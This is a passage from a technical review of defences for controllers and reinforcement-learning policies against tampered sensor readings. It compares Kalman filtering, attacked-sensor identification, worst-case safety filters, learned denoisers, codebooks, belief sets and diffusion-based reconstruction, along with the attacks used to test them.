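Without an attack, no method dropped the pole. Under the half-second encoder attack, some of the alternatives still kept the pole upright. In every longer scenario, all the alternatives and the undefended controller failed in all 50 runs, which implies a true failure rate above about 94% for each, at 95% confidence. The method that identified and excluded the attacked sensor failed far less often in every attack scenario.

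### Why prediction alone fails

When a filter does not use its sensor readings, its gain is zero and the earlier error recursion becomes e' = a e + w. Nothing corrects the old error, and on an unstable plant each step enlarges it. With the standard dimensions of this simulated cart and pole, a small error in the estimated lean grows about 7-fold in half a second and 53-fold in one second, so an error of 0.1 degrees when the alarm sounds exceeds 5 degrees a second later. The calculated growth over three seconds is about 150,000-fold, but the pole falls long before then.

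The outlier-resistant filters fail for the same reason. They are useful against a few wild readings because the next good reading corrects the prediction. During a long attack no good reading arrives, so a filter that resists the false ones has only its predictions left. Merging the sensors makes this worse, because a filter that gives little weight to a position combining the encoder and the camera also loses the camera's correct measurement.

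A learned policy would not solve the problem, because it would act on much the same drifting estimate. On a stable tank the prediction error stays bounded, so the prediction-only method might work well enough. The result therefore applies to plants that need continual correction, where half a second is a more realistic limit than several seconds.

### Working out which sensor is wrong

Andersson and Dán's method maintains an estimate of the probability that each sensor is under attack. It starts from a diagram of which sensors contribute to which parts of the merged reading. The detector checks each part separately by adding up evidence from successive innovations. If the position and velocity alarms go off together, the encoder is the most likely source because it contributes to both, whereas the camera and the inertial sensor would have to be wrong at the same time to produce the same pattern.

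A simplified example shows how much one set of alarms reveals. Suppose that:

- each sensor has a 1% prior probability of being under attack;
- each alarm sounds falsely 5% of the time and misses an attack 30% of the time;
- only the camera supplies the angle, and only the inertial sensor supplies the angular velocity.

If the position and velocity alarms sound while the other two stay quiet, Bayes' rule raises the encoder's probability from 1% to 65%. The probabilities for the camera and the inertial sensor each rise only to 1.7%. A second, independent set of the same alarms would raise the encoder's probability above 99%. Real alarms tend to persist once they start, so the method's model uses different false-alarm probabilities for new alarms and those already sounding.

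Once the method flags a sensor as suspect, it excludes that sensor from the merging step. It also returns to an estimate stored before the attack could do much damage and reruns the Kalman filter from there without the suspect sensor. This removes the error that earlier false readings left in the estimate, as long as the stored history goes back far enough.

When the alarms leave the matter uncertain, the method can choose a force that makes the two explanations easier to tell apart. Let x̂₀ be the estimate from all sensors and x̂₁ the estimate without the suspect one. The model divides the plant's next state into f(x), its motion without a push, and g(x)u, the effect of a push u. The difference between the two predicted readings is then

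```
[ f(x̂₀) − f(x̂₁) ]  +  [ g(x̂₀) − g(x̂₁) ] u
```

The method picks the u that makes this difference largest relative to the filter's uncertainty while keeping both predictions within safe limits. It then compares the next reading with the two predictions and updates the sensor's probability. If a push has the same effect in every state, the second bracket is zero and probing provides no information. The same cancellation makes a watermark ineffective on a linear plant.

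On the cart and pole, the effect of a push depends only on the pole's angle, so probing can expose a false cart position only if the error has also changed the estimated angle. Even then the signal is weak, because with the standard dimensions a push turns a pole leaning by 0.15 radians only about 1% less than an upright one.

Probing also disturbs the balance, so the method probes only when the probability that a sensor is under attack lies within a chosen range. Andersson and Dán justify this with a simpler problem in which an observer can pay for a more accurate test. Suppose the cheap test has the error rates above, and the expensive one has 2% false alarms and 10% misses. At a probability of 50%, the expensive test cuts the chance of a wrong verdict from 17.5% to 6%. At 1%, it makes no difference, because the sensor would probably still be sound even after a positive result.

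The method probed between 50% and 59% when the range was tuned on simulated attacks, and never probed when it was tuned on data without attacks. The version without probing still failed much less often than the alternatives, so most of the benefit over ordinary filters does not require probing. Probing helped most when several sensors came under attack. In the two-sensor scenario, for example, the method with probing cleared the encoder sooner after the encoder attack ended at 6 seconds, while the attack on the inertial sensor continued.

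The attacks were easier to detect than a stealthy drift would be. A sudden bias of 0.5 triggers the detector, and the method needs those alarms to form its beliefs. A drift that stays below the alarm threshold would give it little information, and Andersson and Dán did not test one. The method also needs enough uncompromised sensors to observe the plant. In the scenario that involved all three sensors, the attacker biased only one at a time.

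### Guarding the action when the estimate may be wrong

Another approach accepts that the estimate may be wrong and allows only actions that are safe in every state the plant might be in. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) does this for neural networks that estimate a state from images or other sensor data. The method addresses the weakness that Arnström and Teixeira exploited, a safety filter's reliance on a single false estimate.

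At each step, GUARDIAN considers every observation within ε of the one it received. A verification program calculates lower and upper bounds on the network's output over that set. GUARDIAN then widens the bounds by e, the largest error the network makes on unperturbed observations. If ε and e are correct, the resulting box must contain the true state.

Before deployment, a computer also calculates a function V(x) for the plant. V(x) is the smallest safety margin the plant will ever have if it starts at x, with the best possible control and the worst permitted disturbances. A negative value means that a disturbance can force the plant out of the safe set. The filter then follows a simple rule:

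```
keep the proposed action   if it leads to V ≥ 0 from every state in the box
otherwise                  use the action with the largest worst-case V
```

Rober and colleagues prove that, for plants with one control input, the true state stays safe if two further conditions hold. Near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of control must help every state in the box, and the box must be small enough for such a direction to exist.

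In the first test, an aircraft taxied at 5 metres per second along a runway whose edges were 10 metres from the centreline. A network estimated its position and heading from images of 8 by 16 pixels, and an attacker who knew the network could alter each pixel value by up to 0.021. The attack steered the aircraft off the runway without the filter, but not with it. For about 3 metres, the box of possible states extended past the runway's edge, but full right rudder was the safe response for every state in the box. The calculation took 0.032 seconds per step, within the control interval of 0.1 seconds.

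Rober and colleagues also simulated a vehicle that located itself by its distances to four landmarks, with ε = 0.05. The attack caused larger errors when three of the landmarks lay roughly along a diagonal than when all four formed a square. In the vulnerable places, GUARDIAN's boxes grew and its filter intervened earlier. GUARDIAN kept all the sampled trajectories safe, while a standard safety filter using a single estimate did not.

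In the last example, the state must stay between −1 and 1, and the sensor is much less informative near the lower limit. With ε = 0.1, tampering can shift the estimate by about 0.4 near −0.95 but only about 0.02 near 0.95. A design that allows for the largest error everywhere therefore keeps the plant needlessly far from the upper limit. GUARDIAN let the plant approach the upper limit and intervened at the lower one.

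All three nominal controllers were hand-designed. The safety proof makes no assumption about how the proposed action was chosen, so a learned policy could replace them, though the experiments do not show how well it would perform once the filter corrected its actions. A Kalman filter could also supply the box, using the error bound derived earlier for one-state plants.

The guarantee depends on the assumed ε and e, and it does not cover an attacker who can exceed ε. The method also scales poorly, because the usual way to compute V stores a value at every point of a grid. With 50 points per dimension, the grid needs 125,000 points for the aircraft's three states and would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ for Hopper's 11 observed quantities.

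### Correcting the input of a learned policy

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested a learned policy that controls the speed of small drones on fixed urban routes, with about 65 aircraft per episode. Each second, the policy chooses whether a drone slows down, holds its speed or speeds up. It was trained by reinforcement learning on accurate satellite positions. Zongo and Wei then left the policy unchanged and attacked its input so that aircraft appeared to be farther apart and closing more slowly than they were.

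A number R between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the attack. The largest error is 60R metres on each position axis and 2R metres per second in speed, while headings stay accurate. The defence assumes a strength R_max and computes the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions. In practice, it moves each pair of aircraft towards each other by up to 60R_max metres per axis and adjusts their speeds so that they approach each other faster.

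Zongo and Wei tested two versions of the defence. One gave this worst case to the policy as a corrected observation. The other left the observation unchanged and overrode any action that failed a safety test computed from the worst case. The table shows near collisions (approaches within 100 metres) per episode for the corrected observation with R_max = 0.7. Each figure comes from 100 episodes.

| R | Largest position error per axis | Uncorrected | Corrected |
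|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.35 | 21 m | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1.00 | 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Averaging these six rows gives 0.27 without correction and 0.035 with it. Zongo and Wei tested 21 levels and report averages of 0.24 and 0.02. With accurate satellite data, the figures correspond to 2 near collisions without correction and 8 with it, a difference that chance could explain. The choice of R_max matters more. At 0.1 the correction was too small to help against moderate or strong attacks, and with accurate data a value of 1.0 caused more near collisions than no correction.

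Overriding actions barely helped, although it used the same worst-case calculation. The safety test considered only the next second, but the policy had learned to resolve conflicts through sequences of speed changes over a longer period. When Zongo and Wei gave closing speed more weight in the test, the overrides became more disruptive, and at the highest weight the results were worse than with no filter. They note that action filtering, unlike correcting the observation, can still offer a formal guarantee.

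The experiment shows that changing only the input can protect a fixed learned policy, but unlike a Kalman filter, this defence has no memory and does not try to find the most likely state. The attack was also unusually easy for it to counter, because the attacker moves aircraft apart in the policy's input and the correction moves them back together. If the attacker uses the full budget at R = 0.7, a correction with R_max = 0.7 nearly restores the true positions. An attacker aware of the correction could instead make distant aircraft appear close. The correction would then bring them closer still, and the policy might brake unnecessarily. Zongo and Wei did not test this or measure how much the extra caution slows traffic.

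### The missing comparison

The most direct test of the defence would be to run the same learned policy with and without a Kalman filter, under perturbations optimised against each version. No published experiment appears to have done this. *State-augmented deep reinforcement learning for active flow control around an elliptical cylinder* gives its policy Kalman estimates alongside the raw observations, to deal with noise rather than attacks. An attacker could still reach the policy through the raw observations.

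*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) reports the closest result. The paper describes a recovery policy, trained for simulated drones and rovers, that takes over when a detector finds an attack. A model of the vehicle's motion uses a history recorded before the attack to replace the state values that depend on the attacked sensor, while the other sensors stay in use. With this reconstruction, 13.5% of the safety violations that the attacks were meant to cause occurred, compared with 67.9% for a policy trained and run without it. When reconstruction was combined with the vehicle's ordinary controller, the rate was 60.4%, so neither the learned policy nor the reconstruction was enough alone.

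That comparison does not isolate the estimator's effect, because Dash and colleagues trained the two policies separately. The attacks were also sensor biases rather than perturbations optimised against the full system. In a separate test of 10 missions, the standard sensor fusion in the drone's autopilot had a mean squared position error of 18.9 under attack, compared with 3.3 for the reconstruction. As in the cart-and-pole result, replacing only the attacked sensor's readings worked much better than continuing to merge them with those from the other sensors.

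The missing experiment would run one trained policy, with frozen weights, on raw readings and on a Kalman filter's estimates. In both cases the attacker would alter the same sensors by the same ε, before any filtering. A third version would pass the readings through a moving average with the same lag as the Kalman filter, to show whether any benefit comes from the plant model or just from smoothing. The plants should include a stable one such as a tank, an unstable one such as the cart and pole, and a walking or hopping robot. For each plant, some runs should use an exact model and others a model with the wrong actuator strength.

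Several kinds of attack are necessary, since a filter that stops one may pass another:

- **Random perturbations** show how much of the effect is ordinary noise reduction.
- **Gradient attacks on the policy alone** represent an unaware attacker. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two on a fixed HalfCheetah policy: one pushes the policy towards a chosen action, and the other lowers the future reward that a second network predicts.
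- **Constant biases and slow waves** pass through a Kalman filter most easily.
- **A learned adversary**, trained separately against each version, represents an aware attacker. Zhang and colleagues showed that a worst-case adversary exists for any fixed policy, but here it must also receive the filter's current estimate.

Each version's score should be the lowest average reward that any of these attacks achieves. The adversaries need equal training time, since a poorly trained one would make the filter appear protective. The filter's benefit is then the share of the lost reward that it restores:

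```
(filtered under attack − raw under attack) / (raw without attack − raw under attack)
```

For the Hopper policy described earlier, whose reward fell from 3,168 to 734 under the strongest attack, a filter that raised the attacked reward to 1,951 would restore half of the loss. Experimenters should also report the filtered reward without an attack, because the filter's lag may lower the reward even then, and should repeat the test on several separately trained policies. If the filter stops the gradient attacks but not the learned adversary, it protects only against attackers who do not know about it. If it still helps against both the learned adversary and the slow biases, the perturbations that pass through it do little harm to that policy, which linear analysis cannot establish.

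## Simulation experiments with learned denoisers

Researchers have tested learned denoisers by running the same trained policy with and without one and computing attacks against both versions. Kalman filters have not yet been tested this way. In two studies on simulated robots, denoisers helped against attackers who did not know about them, but the studies' results conflict for attackers who did.

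### A recurrent denoiser on five robots

Xiong and colleagues used five robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator: Hopper, HalfCheetah, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, and Humanoid. Each robot had two trained policies, which stayed fixed throughout. One was trained with the TD3 algorithm and always gives the same action for the same input, while the other was trained with PPO and samples its action from a learned distribution.

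The detector and the denoiser described earlier are both variational autoencoders with recurrent layers. An encoder takes the sequence of observations and outputs a mean and a variance for each of several latent variables. The network samples each variable using its mean and variance, and a decoder turns the samples into an observation.

The researchers recorded 10,000 undisturbed runs of 1,000 observations for each of the three simpler robots, and 20,000 runs for Ant and Humanoid. They then computed two attacks on the recordings. The opposite attack searches for the falsified observation that changes the action most, and the Q-function attack searches for the one that leads to the action with the lowest predicted future reward. They used two other attacks only in the tests: a learned adversary, and an attack that used a planner to find a harmful sequence of actions and then falsified observations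 to make the policy carry it out.

The table shows average rewards for the TD3 policies against the learned adversary, which did not know about the defence.

| Robot | Budget ε | Defended, no attack | Undefended, attack | Defended, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,506 | 267 | 2,814 |
| Walker2d | 0.1 | 4,712 | 187 | 4,772 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 8,935 | 1,017 | 8,174 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,804 | −893 | 2,809 |
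| Humanoid | 0.15 | 5,438 | 585 | 5,130 |

The denoiser had never trained on this attack. Results for the PPO policies were more mixed. The same adversary reduced the defended Walker2d policy's reward to 1,393, about a third of its clean reward, and the Q-function attack reduced the defended Ant policy's reward from 5,538 to 1,042.

Without an attack, the defended policies kept 91% to 100% of their original reward, largely because the detector wrongly flagged at most 5% of clean observations and passed the rest through unchanged.

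Xiong and colleagues also compared their denoiser with Zhang and colleagues' 2021 method, which trains a policy alongside a learning adversary. Under the worst of the four attacks, the denoiser did better in five of ten cases. Four of those five used TD3 policies, whereas Zhang and colleagues' policies were trained with PPO. With PPO policies, the denoiser did better only on Hopper, so the training algorithm may account for much of its apparent success.

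Under the opposite attack, the denoiser's average error per component was between 15% and 41% of the budget. However, the bound on lost reward discussed earlier depends on the largest error, and an attacker who knows about the defence looks for observations where the error is large. The worst further loss from such attackers was 28%, which reduced Ant's reward from 3,516 to about 2,530.

### Denoisers without memory, and codebooks

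Luu and colleagues tested a plain autoencoder and a variational one with policies trained by the SAC algorithm on Ant, Hopper, Walker2d, an inverted pendulum and Reacher, a simple robot arm. Both autoencoders correct one observation at a time, without memory or a detector.

They also tested quantisation, which replaces each observation with one from a limited set. One version uses the rounding grid described earlier, and the other uses a learned codebook. To build the codebook, the K-means algorithm groups the states that the robot visits into 100,000 to 500,000 clusters. The policy then receives the cluster centre nearest to the observation, so tampering has no effect unless it changes which centre is nearest.

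The strongest attack in the study was PA-AD, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the direction in which to push the policy. The table shows average rewards under this attack.

| Plant | Undefended, no attack | Undefended | Autoencoder, unaware | Autoencoder, aware | Codebook, unaware | Codebook, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,859 | −962 | 1,384 | −154 | 4,569 | 4,103 |
| Hopper | 3,476 | 1,028 | 1,499 | 1,176 | 2,997 | 2,634 |
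| Walker2d | 6,242 | 1,782 | 3,280 | 3,011 | 5,211 | 5,193 |
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 188 | 489 | 248 | 703 | 597 |
| Reacher | −3.7 | −21.4 | −14.9 | −15.9 | −14.1 | −14.9 |

Against the aware attacker, the autoencoder restored only 6% to 10% of the lost reward on Ant, Hopper and the pendulum, but about 30% on Walker2d and Reacher. Luu and colleagues conclude that denoisers perform about as well as no defence in this setting, which fits their averages over all the attacks but leaves out this difference between plants. The codebook restored 37% to 76% of the lost reward.

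The codebook's centres are averages of states the robot visited, so moving an observation to the nearest centre also removes tampering in directions that normal motion never takes. Ant, with 111 inputs, has many such directions. Rounding each component separately does not remove this tampering. On Ant, the grid spacing was also only a third of the perturbation budget, and the rounded policy's reward fell to 719 under the aware attack.

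The codebook's main drawback is lost precision. It lowered clean reward by about 30% on Ant (from 6,859 to 4,785), 13% on Walker2d and 6% on Hopper. It also increased Ant's training time from 5.3 to 10.5 hours per million steps. The autoencoders trained in 15 to 20 minutes and added less than 2% to the running time. They also lowered Ant's clean reward, by about 13%, because without a detector they processed clean observations as well.

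This comparison slightly favours quantisation, because those policies were trained with the rounding or codebook in place, whereas the autoencoders were added to policies that had already been trained.

The autoencoders reduced performance under random noise. On Hopper, random perturbations within the budget lowered the reward to 2,967 without a defence and to 2,303 with the plain autoencoder. The ranking was the same on Ant and Walker2d. The networks had learned to reverse one kind of deliberately chosen perturbation, so they cannot replace a Kalman filter on a noisy sensor.

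### Why the two studies disagree

In Luu and colleagues' tests of the two autoencoders, giving the attacker knowledge of the defence lowered the reward in 38 of 40 comparisons. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, it lowered the reward in only 16 of 40 and raised it in 23, and the average change was an increase of about 3%. The largest increase came from the opposite attack on Hopper's TD3 policy, where the reward rose from 2,219 to about 3,600, which is what the policy earns without an attack. As explained earlier, such a rise means that the search did not find the strongest aware attack.

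One reason is that the defence denoises an observation only when the detector flags it. The aware attack tried to avoid being flagged, but it chose its perturbation for the harm it would do after denoising. A perturbation that evaded the detector therefore reached the policy without denoising, and the attack had not optimised it for that case.

The published formulas suggest another problem. An attacker avoids an alarm by keeping the incoming observation close to the detector's reconstruction of it. The paper's main text describes the attack this way, but in the appendix the attacker pushes the reconstruction away from the true observation. The incoming observation is always within ε of the true one, so a reconstruction far from the true observation is also far from the incoming one, which triggers the alarm. If the experiments used the appendix formula, the attack was partly working to trigger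 the alarm it was meant to avoid.

Neither problem affects the learned adversary, which trained against the complete defence. Its results still barely changed, with reward rising by about 1% on average. It based each perturbation only on the current observation, although the best attack on a recurrent denoiser also depends on the denoiser's memory. It may also have needed more training.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the random draws inside their networks hinder attackers. Luu and colleagues tested a variational autoencoder, which has such draws, and a plain one, which does not. The aware PA-AD attack reduced both to scores of about −150 on Ant, and on the pendulum the variational version scored 121 against the plain one's 248. However, Luu and colleagues gave the training term that keeps the draws random a weight of only 0.0001, so the network could make them almost predictable. Xiong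 and colleagues gave that term full weight, so randomness may have protected their defence, at least from attackers who did not average it out.

The detector is a less likely explanation, because an attacker who doesn't mind setting off the alarm faces only the denoiser, as in Luu and colleagues' tests.

The recurrent denoiser also did much better against unaware attackers, so the strength of the aware attack cannot explain the whole difference. On Hopper, with the same budget and a learned adversary in both studies, it restored about 76% of the lost reward for the TD3 policy, compared with 19% for the plain autoencoder. Memory may be the reason, since past observations help predict which positions and speeds are plausible next. But the recurrent denoiser also trained on 10 million recorded observations for Hopper alone, and its training could include a penalty on changes in the policy's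 action.

The attacks also differed in timing. Xiong and colleagues attacked only when the predicted future reward was below a threshold, which they tuned to keep attacks infrequent. Between attacks, the recurrent denoiser received true observations, which made the next false one easier to correct. Luu and colleagues attacked at every step. Separating these causes would require training denoisers with and without memory on the same data and attacking the same policy continuously.

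The evidence that denoisers fail against aware attackers is therefore stronger than the evidence that they withstand them, but the evidence of failure comes from denoisers without memory. Xiong and colleagues' results don't show how well a recurrent denoiser would withstand a competent aware attack.

### How to test a defence against an aware attacker

Weak attacks have made other defences look good as well. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) recounts that policies trained to respond smoothly to small changes were not robust enough against stronger attacks, and that training against a learned adversary worked better. The rules proposed earlier for testing a Kalman filter apply here too. The learned adversary needs access to the defence's memory, and the defence should be judged by the lowest reward from any attack. The problems in the two denoiser studies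 suggest four more rules.

1. **Attack each path separately.** One search should keep the detector quiet and maximise the harm from the raw observation. Another should ignore the alarm and maximise the harm after denoising.
2. **Average out the randomness.** Suppose the useful part of a gradient has size 1 and the random draws add noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single draw then points the right way 58% of the time, but the average of 100 draws does so 98% of the time.
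3. **Do not rely on gradients through rounding.** A codebook's output stays constant until it jumps to another centre, so its true gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can instead compute the policy's action for every centre in advance. Checking whether a falsified observation within the budget can reach a given centre is then a linear programming problem.
4. **Raise the budget** until it no longer limits the attacker. If the reward stays high even then, the search is probably failing.

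The codebook results need the third check. In 6 of the 20 comparisons, the aware attackers did worse than the unaware ones, which suggests that their gradients were misleading. The codebook may be as robust as it appears, or gradient attacks may be a poor way to find its weaknesses.

Combined defences still need such tests. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) averages three versions of each observation: the output of an autoencoder trained on clean data, a projection onto the main directions in which normal observations vary, and the incoming observation with a little random noise added. Even if the first two removed all the tampering, a third of it would remain in the average, because adding noise does not remove it.

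### Keeping a set of possible states

Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, replace the single estimate with a set of states the plant might be in. They call this set the belief. At each step, their method does the following:

```
M'     = all states the plant could have reached from the old set M
M      = the members of M' that lie within ε of the new reading
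action = the one whose worst predicted result over M is best
```

If the model and ε are correct, M always contains the true state. For example, if ε is 3 cm and the first reading of a tank's level is 40 cm, the true level is between 37 and 43 cm. If the pump then adds between 0.3 and 0.7 cm, the level must be between 37.3 and 43.7 cm. A second reading of 44 cm allows only levels from 41 to 47 cm, so M shrinks to the range from 41 to 43.7 cm.

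An attacker who changes the readings abruptly therefore reveals information, but one who adds a constant bias does not. If the level stays at 40 cm and every reading is 43 cm, the set of possible levels remains 40 to 46 cm. When errors in both directions are equally bad, the policy minimises the worst case by acting as if the level were in the middle of the set, which is the false reading. The water then settles 3 cm too low, as it would without a defence. Pessimism helps when errors in one direction are worse, for example if the tank might overflow.

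Computing the exact set is not feasible for most continuous plants, so Sun and Zheng trained a recurrent network to produce 30 guesses at the true state, using runs with random actions and perturbations. All 30 guesses may miss the true state, so the guarantee no longer applies.

They tested this version in a maze of 10 by 10 units, where an agent moves half a unit per step. The agent earns 200 points for finding the gold, and loses 50 for hitting a bomb and 1 for each step. When the PA-AD attack could shift each observed coordinate by up to 0.5, an ordinary policy scored −36 and theirs scored 177.

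Under a gradient attack with the same budget, an agent that assumed the worst case over every state within ε scored −71, an ordinary policy acting on one learned guess scored 46, and the full method scored 176. Each average covers only ten episodes, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the method needs both the belief and the pessimism. Without the belief, the worst case includes so many states that the agent cannot act sensibly. Sun and Zheng say that attackers who could exploit or manipulate the belief remain an open problem.

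### Reconstructing images with a diffusion model

For policies that receive images, Sun and Zheng use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from an image in small steps. The model starts from the game screen the agent received, rather than from the pure noise usually used to generate a new image, and runs only some of the steps. This moves the screen towards images that occur in undisturbed play. The method generates four cleaned versions of the screen and chooses the action whose worst case across them is best.

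In the Atari game Pong, scores run from −21 to 21. With a budget of 15/255 per pixel, the PA-AD attack reduced an ordinary policy's score to −21, while the defended policy scored 19.3. In Freeway, where the agent crosses a busy road, the ordinary policy scored 0 under attack and the defended policy scored 28.8, compared with 34 for an undefended policy without an attack. The diffusion model accounted for nearly all of the improvement in Pong, since an ordinary policy scored 18.8 when the model cleaned its input without the pessimistic rule.

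These perturbations are easy to recognise. A white bar in Pong always has a brightness of 236 out of 255, but the attack changes its pixels to values between 221 and 251, a variation that never occurs in the game itself. A model trained on unaltered screens can therefore remove much of the perturbation without learning how the game works.

The defence processed only 6.6 screens per second in Pong, compared with 502 for a policy trained to respond smoothly. A faster diffusion model processed 93 but was less reliable under the strongest attacks.

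Sun and Zheng say that their method does not need to know the attacker's budget, and they found that extra denoising steps take more time but do not reduce reward. However, the faster model's test settings in Pong varied with the attack and the budget, neither of which a defender would know in advance.

DMBP, another diffusion denoiser, has a similar drawback. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that DMBP withstands random noise and two kinds of gradient attack, but that the user must set the number of diffusion steps by hand for each type and scale of noise. The best number also differed between the study's datasets.

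During training, Sun and Zheng used an attack that targeted the policy's predicted rewards without passing through the diffusion model. If their test attacks did the same, the high scores show protection only against attackers who are unaware of the defence.

### False images that look real

A denoiser corrects observations that look abnormal. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces SHIFT, an attack that produces normal-looking images. The team includes both designers of the 2024 defence. SHIFT trains its own diffusion model to generate the next image from recent images and actions. As it generates an image, it adjusts the result towards one that makes the policy choose a harmful action. An autoencoder trained on clean images then helps keep the image realistic.

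SHIFT has two versions. SHIFT-O starts from the true history and edits the current scene, for example by removing a pedestrian from a crossing. SHIFT-I continues from the false images it has already shown, so the policy receives a consistent but imaginary sequence, such as one in which the car has already passed the crossing.

The table shows average rewards for the 2024 defence and DMBP when SHIFT attacks at every step. AirSim is a driving simulator.

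| Task | Undefended, no attack | 2024 defence, SHIFT-O | 2024 defence, SHIFT-I | DMBP, SHIFT-O | DMBP, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −14.0 | −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Conventional attacks with a budget of 15/255 had left the 2024 defence with about 29 points in Freeway. Sun and Zheng note that an agent that ignores its observations and always moves forward scores around 21. The defended policy therefore did about as well under SHIFT-O as an agent with no observations, and worse under SHIFT-I.

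The attack also worked on a policy with continuous actions in a highway driving simulator. With DMBP, the policy scored 22.5 without an attack and 16.8 under a conventional gradient attack, but only 4.4 under SHIFT-O and 2.5 under SHIFT-I.

Attacking less often made SHIFT-O much weaker in some tasks. In the shooting game Doom, where the undefended policy normally scores 75, DMBP scored 65 when SHIFT-O was limited to a quarter of the steps, but −256 when SHIFT-I was limited in the same way. The limit applies only to SHIFT-I's deliberate push towards a harmful action. Between attacks, SHIFT-I keeps replacing images to maintain its imaginary sequence.

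Two statistical alarms that compared consecutive images did not detect either version in Freeway, although one of them accumulates small deviations over time. Both alarms detected the conventional attacks with a budget of 15/255. A detector for computer-generated images flagged more than 95% of ordinary diffusion output but fewer than 5% of SHIFT's images. Sun and colleagues suspect that the push towards harmful actions makes the images less typical of a diffusion model, and so more like real images to this detector.

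SHIFT-I resembles the attack in Khazraei and Pajic's proof, which sends the controller readings from an imaginary plant. In both attacks the observations are consistent with each other, so an estimator that checks only for consistency has nothing to correct. The defence is also similar, as Sun and colleagues point out that a single true observation can expose SHIFT-I before it succeeds. SHIFT-O stays closer to the real scene, but it may make objects vanish abruptly. Sun and colleagues found no attack that changes a scene's meaning while closely matching both the history and the real scene.

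These results do not show that diffusion defences fail within the budgets their designers tested, because SHIFT can change a pixel by any amount. It also assumes an attacker who knows the policy and the defence, receives the true images in real time and can replace them. Generating one image took about 0.2 seconds on a desktop graphics card, which is too slow for many control loops. The attack does show that a per-pixel budget excludes some of the most harmful changes, such as removing a car that occupies only a small part of the image.

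Sun and Zheng had suggested in 2024 that combining diffusion with a model of past observations might stop attacks that change a scene's meaning. DMBP already uses past observations, and SHIFT still defeated it. A belief set with an explicit model would offer a different check. If no state the plant could have reached lies within ε of the new reading, the set becomes empty, so either the model or the assumed budget is wrong. This check is practical for a plant with a few states, but nobody can compute such a set exactly for a camera image.

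### What the robot benchmarks leave out

The MuJoCo experiments give the policy a complete list of positions and velocities. A real robot would have to estimate some of these from separate sensors with different errors and sampling rates. The experiments therefore test whether a denoiser can undo tampering, but not whether it can infer quantities that no sensor measures.

The perturbed readings also need not be physically consistent. An attacker can raise a joint's reported angle while lowering its reported speed. Hopper's control step lasts 0.008 seconds, so an angle error that alternates between +0.075 and −0.075 radians implies an added speed of about 19 radians per second. A denoiser with memory can exploit such contradictions, and a Kalman filter that uses only the angle readings would remove most of the alternation. Attacks through real sensors may be more consistent and therefore harder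 to correct. They may also do less damage, because keeping positions and velocities consistent limits the attacker's choices.

The robot benchmarks also simplify the problem by assuming that the attacker controls every input, so a denoiser has no trustworthy sensor to compare the others with. In the cart-and-pole experiment described earlier, much of the protection came from sensors that the attacker had not reached.

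Denoisers are easier to train in simulation because the simulator provides the exact state as the target. On hardware, the recorded observations contain noise, bias and delay, so a denoiser trained to reproduce them would learn some of those errors. The recordings also have to cover the conditions in which the system will operate. If a tank develops a leak that never occurred in the training data, a denoiser may treat the unusual but correct readings as tampering and replace them with normal ones.

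## Policies trained on estimates instead of raw readings

Most of the estimators described so far were added to policies that had been trained without them. On several robots, researchers have compared this with training the policy on the estimator's output from the start, but most of these comparisons did not include an attacker.

### Why adding an estimator later causes trouble

With a linear plant and an exact model, a Kalman filter's estimates behave much like true states. From one step to the next, the estimate follows

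```
x̂' = a x̂ + u + K r
```

where r is the innovation. For the filter with a = 1 and a gain of 0.095, the random term K r has a variance of 0.01, the same as the process noise that moves the true state. A policy trained on true states therefore receives inputs that vary just as its training inputs did. The plant itself varies more. If every action aims to return the plant to its target in one step, the true state has a standard deviation of 0.10 when the policy has perfect information and 0.32 when it has estimates. A policy trained on true states does not allow for this extra variation, as in the earlier overflow example, whereas one trained on estimates is penalised for overflows and can learn to keep the level lower.

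Unfamiliar inputs appear when the model is wrong, the plant is nonlinear or the estimator is a neural network. In *Estimator-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Robust Purely Tactile In-Hand Manipulation*, Röstel, Pitz and colleagues (2023) studied a four-fingered robot hand that turns an object to a requested orientation. The hand points downwards and has no camera, so a network must estimate the object's position and rotation from measurements at the finger joints. The table shows how often the hand succeeded in 1,200 simulated trials per object.

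| Object | Policy receives the true state | Estimator added after training | Estimator retrained for the finished policy | Policy and estimator trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 99% | 73% | 84% | 97% |
| Cuboid | 99% | 67% | 87% | 97% |
| L-shaped block | 98% | 59% | 84% | 94% |
| Apple | 99% | 13% | 62% | 84% |

Röstel and colleagues attribute the losses to two causes. One is that the estimator becomes less accurate once the policy relies on it. For the cube, its average error was 0.09 radians when the policy received true states and 0.24 radians when it received estimates. When a policy has the true orientation, its finger commands contain some information about that orientation. The estimator may have learned to use this information, which is lost when the policy acts on estimates. Estimation errors also cause movements that are missing from the estimator's training data.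 Retraining the estimator while the finished policy acted on its estimates reduced this problem.

The other cause is that some actions make the object hard to track. The policy trained on true states sometimes held the cube with only two fingers, so the cube could tip by an unpredictable amount. The policy trained with the estimator rarely lifted more than one finger at a time. Neither cause arises for a linear plant with an exact model, where actions do not affect the estimation error.

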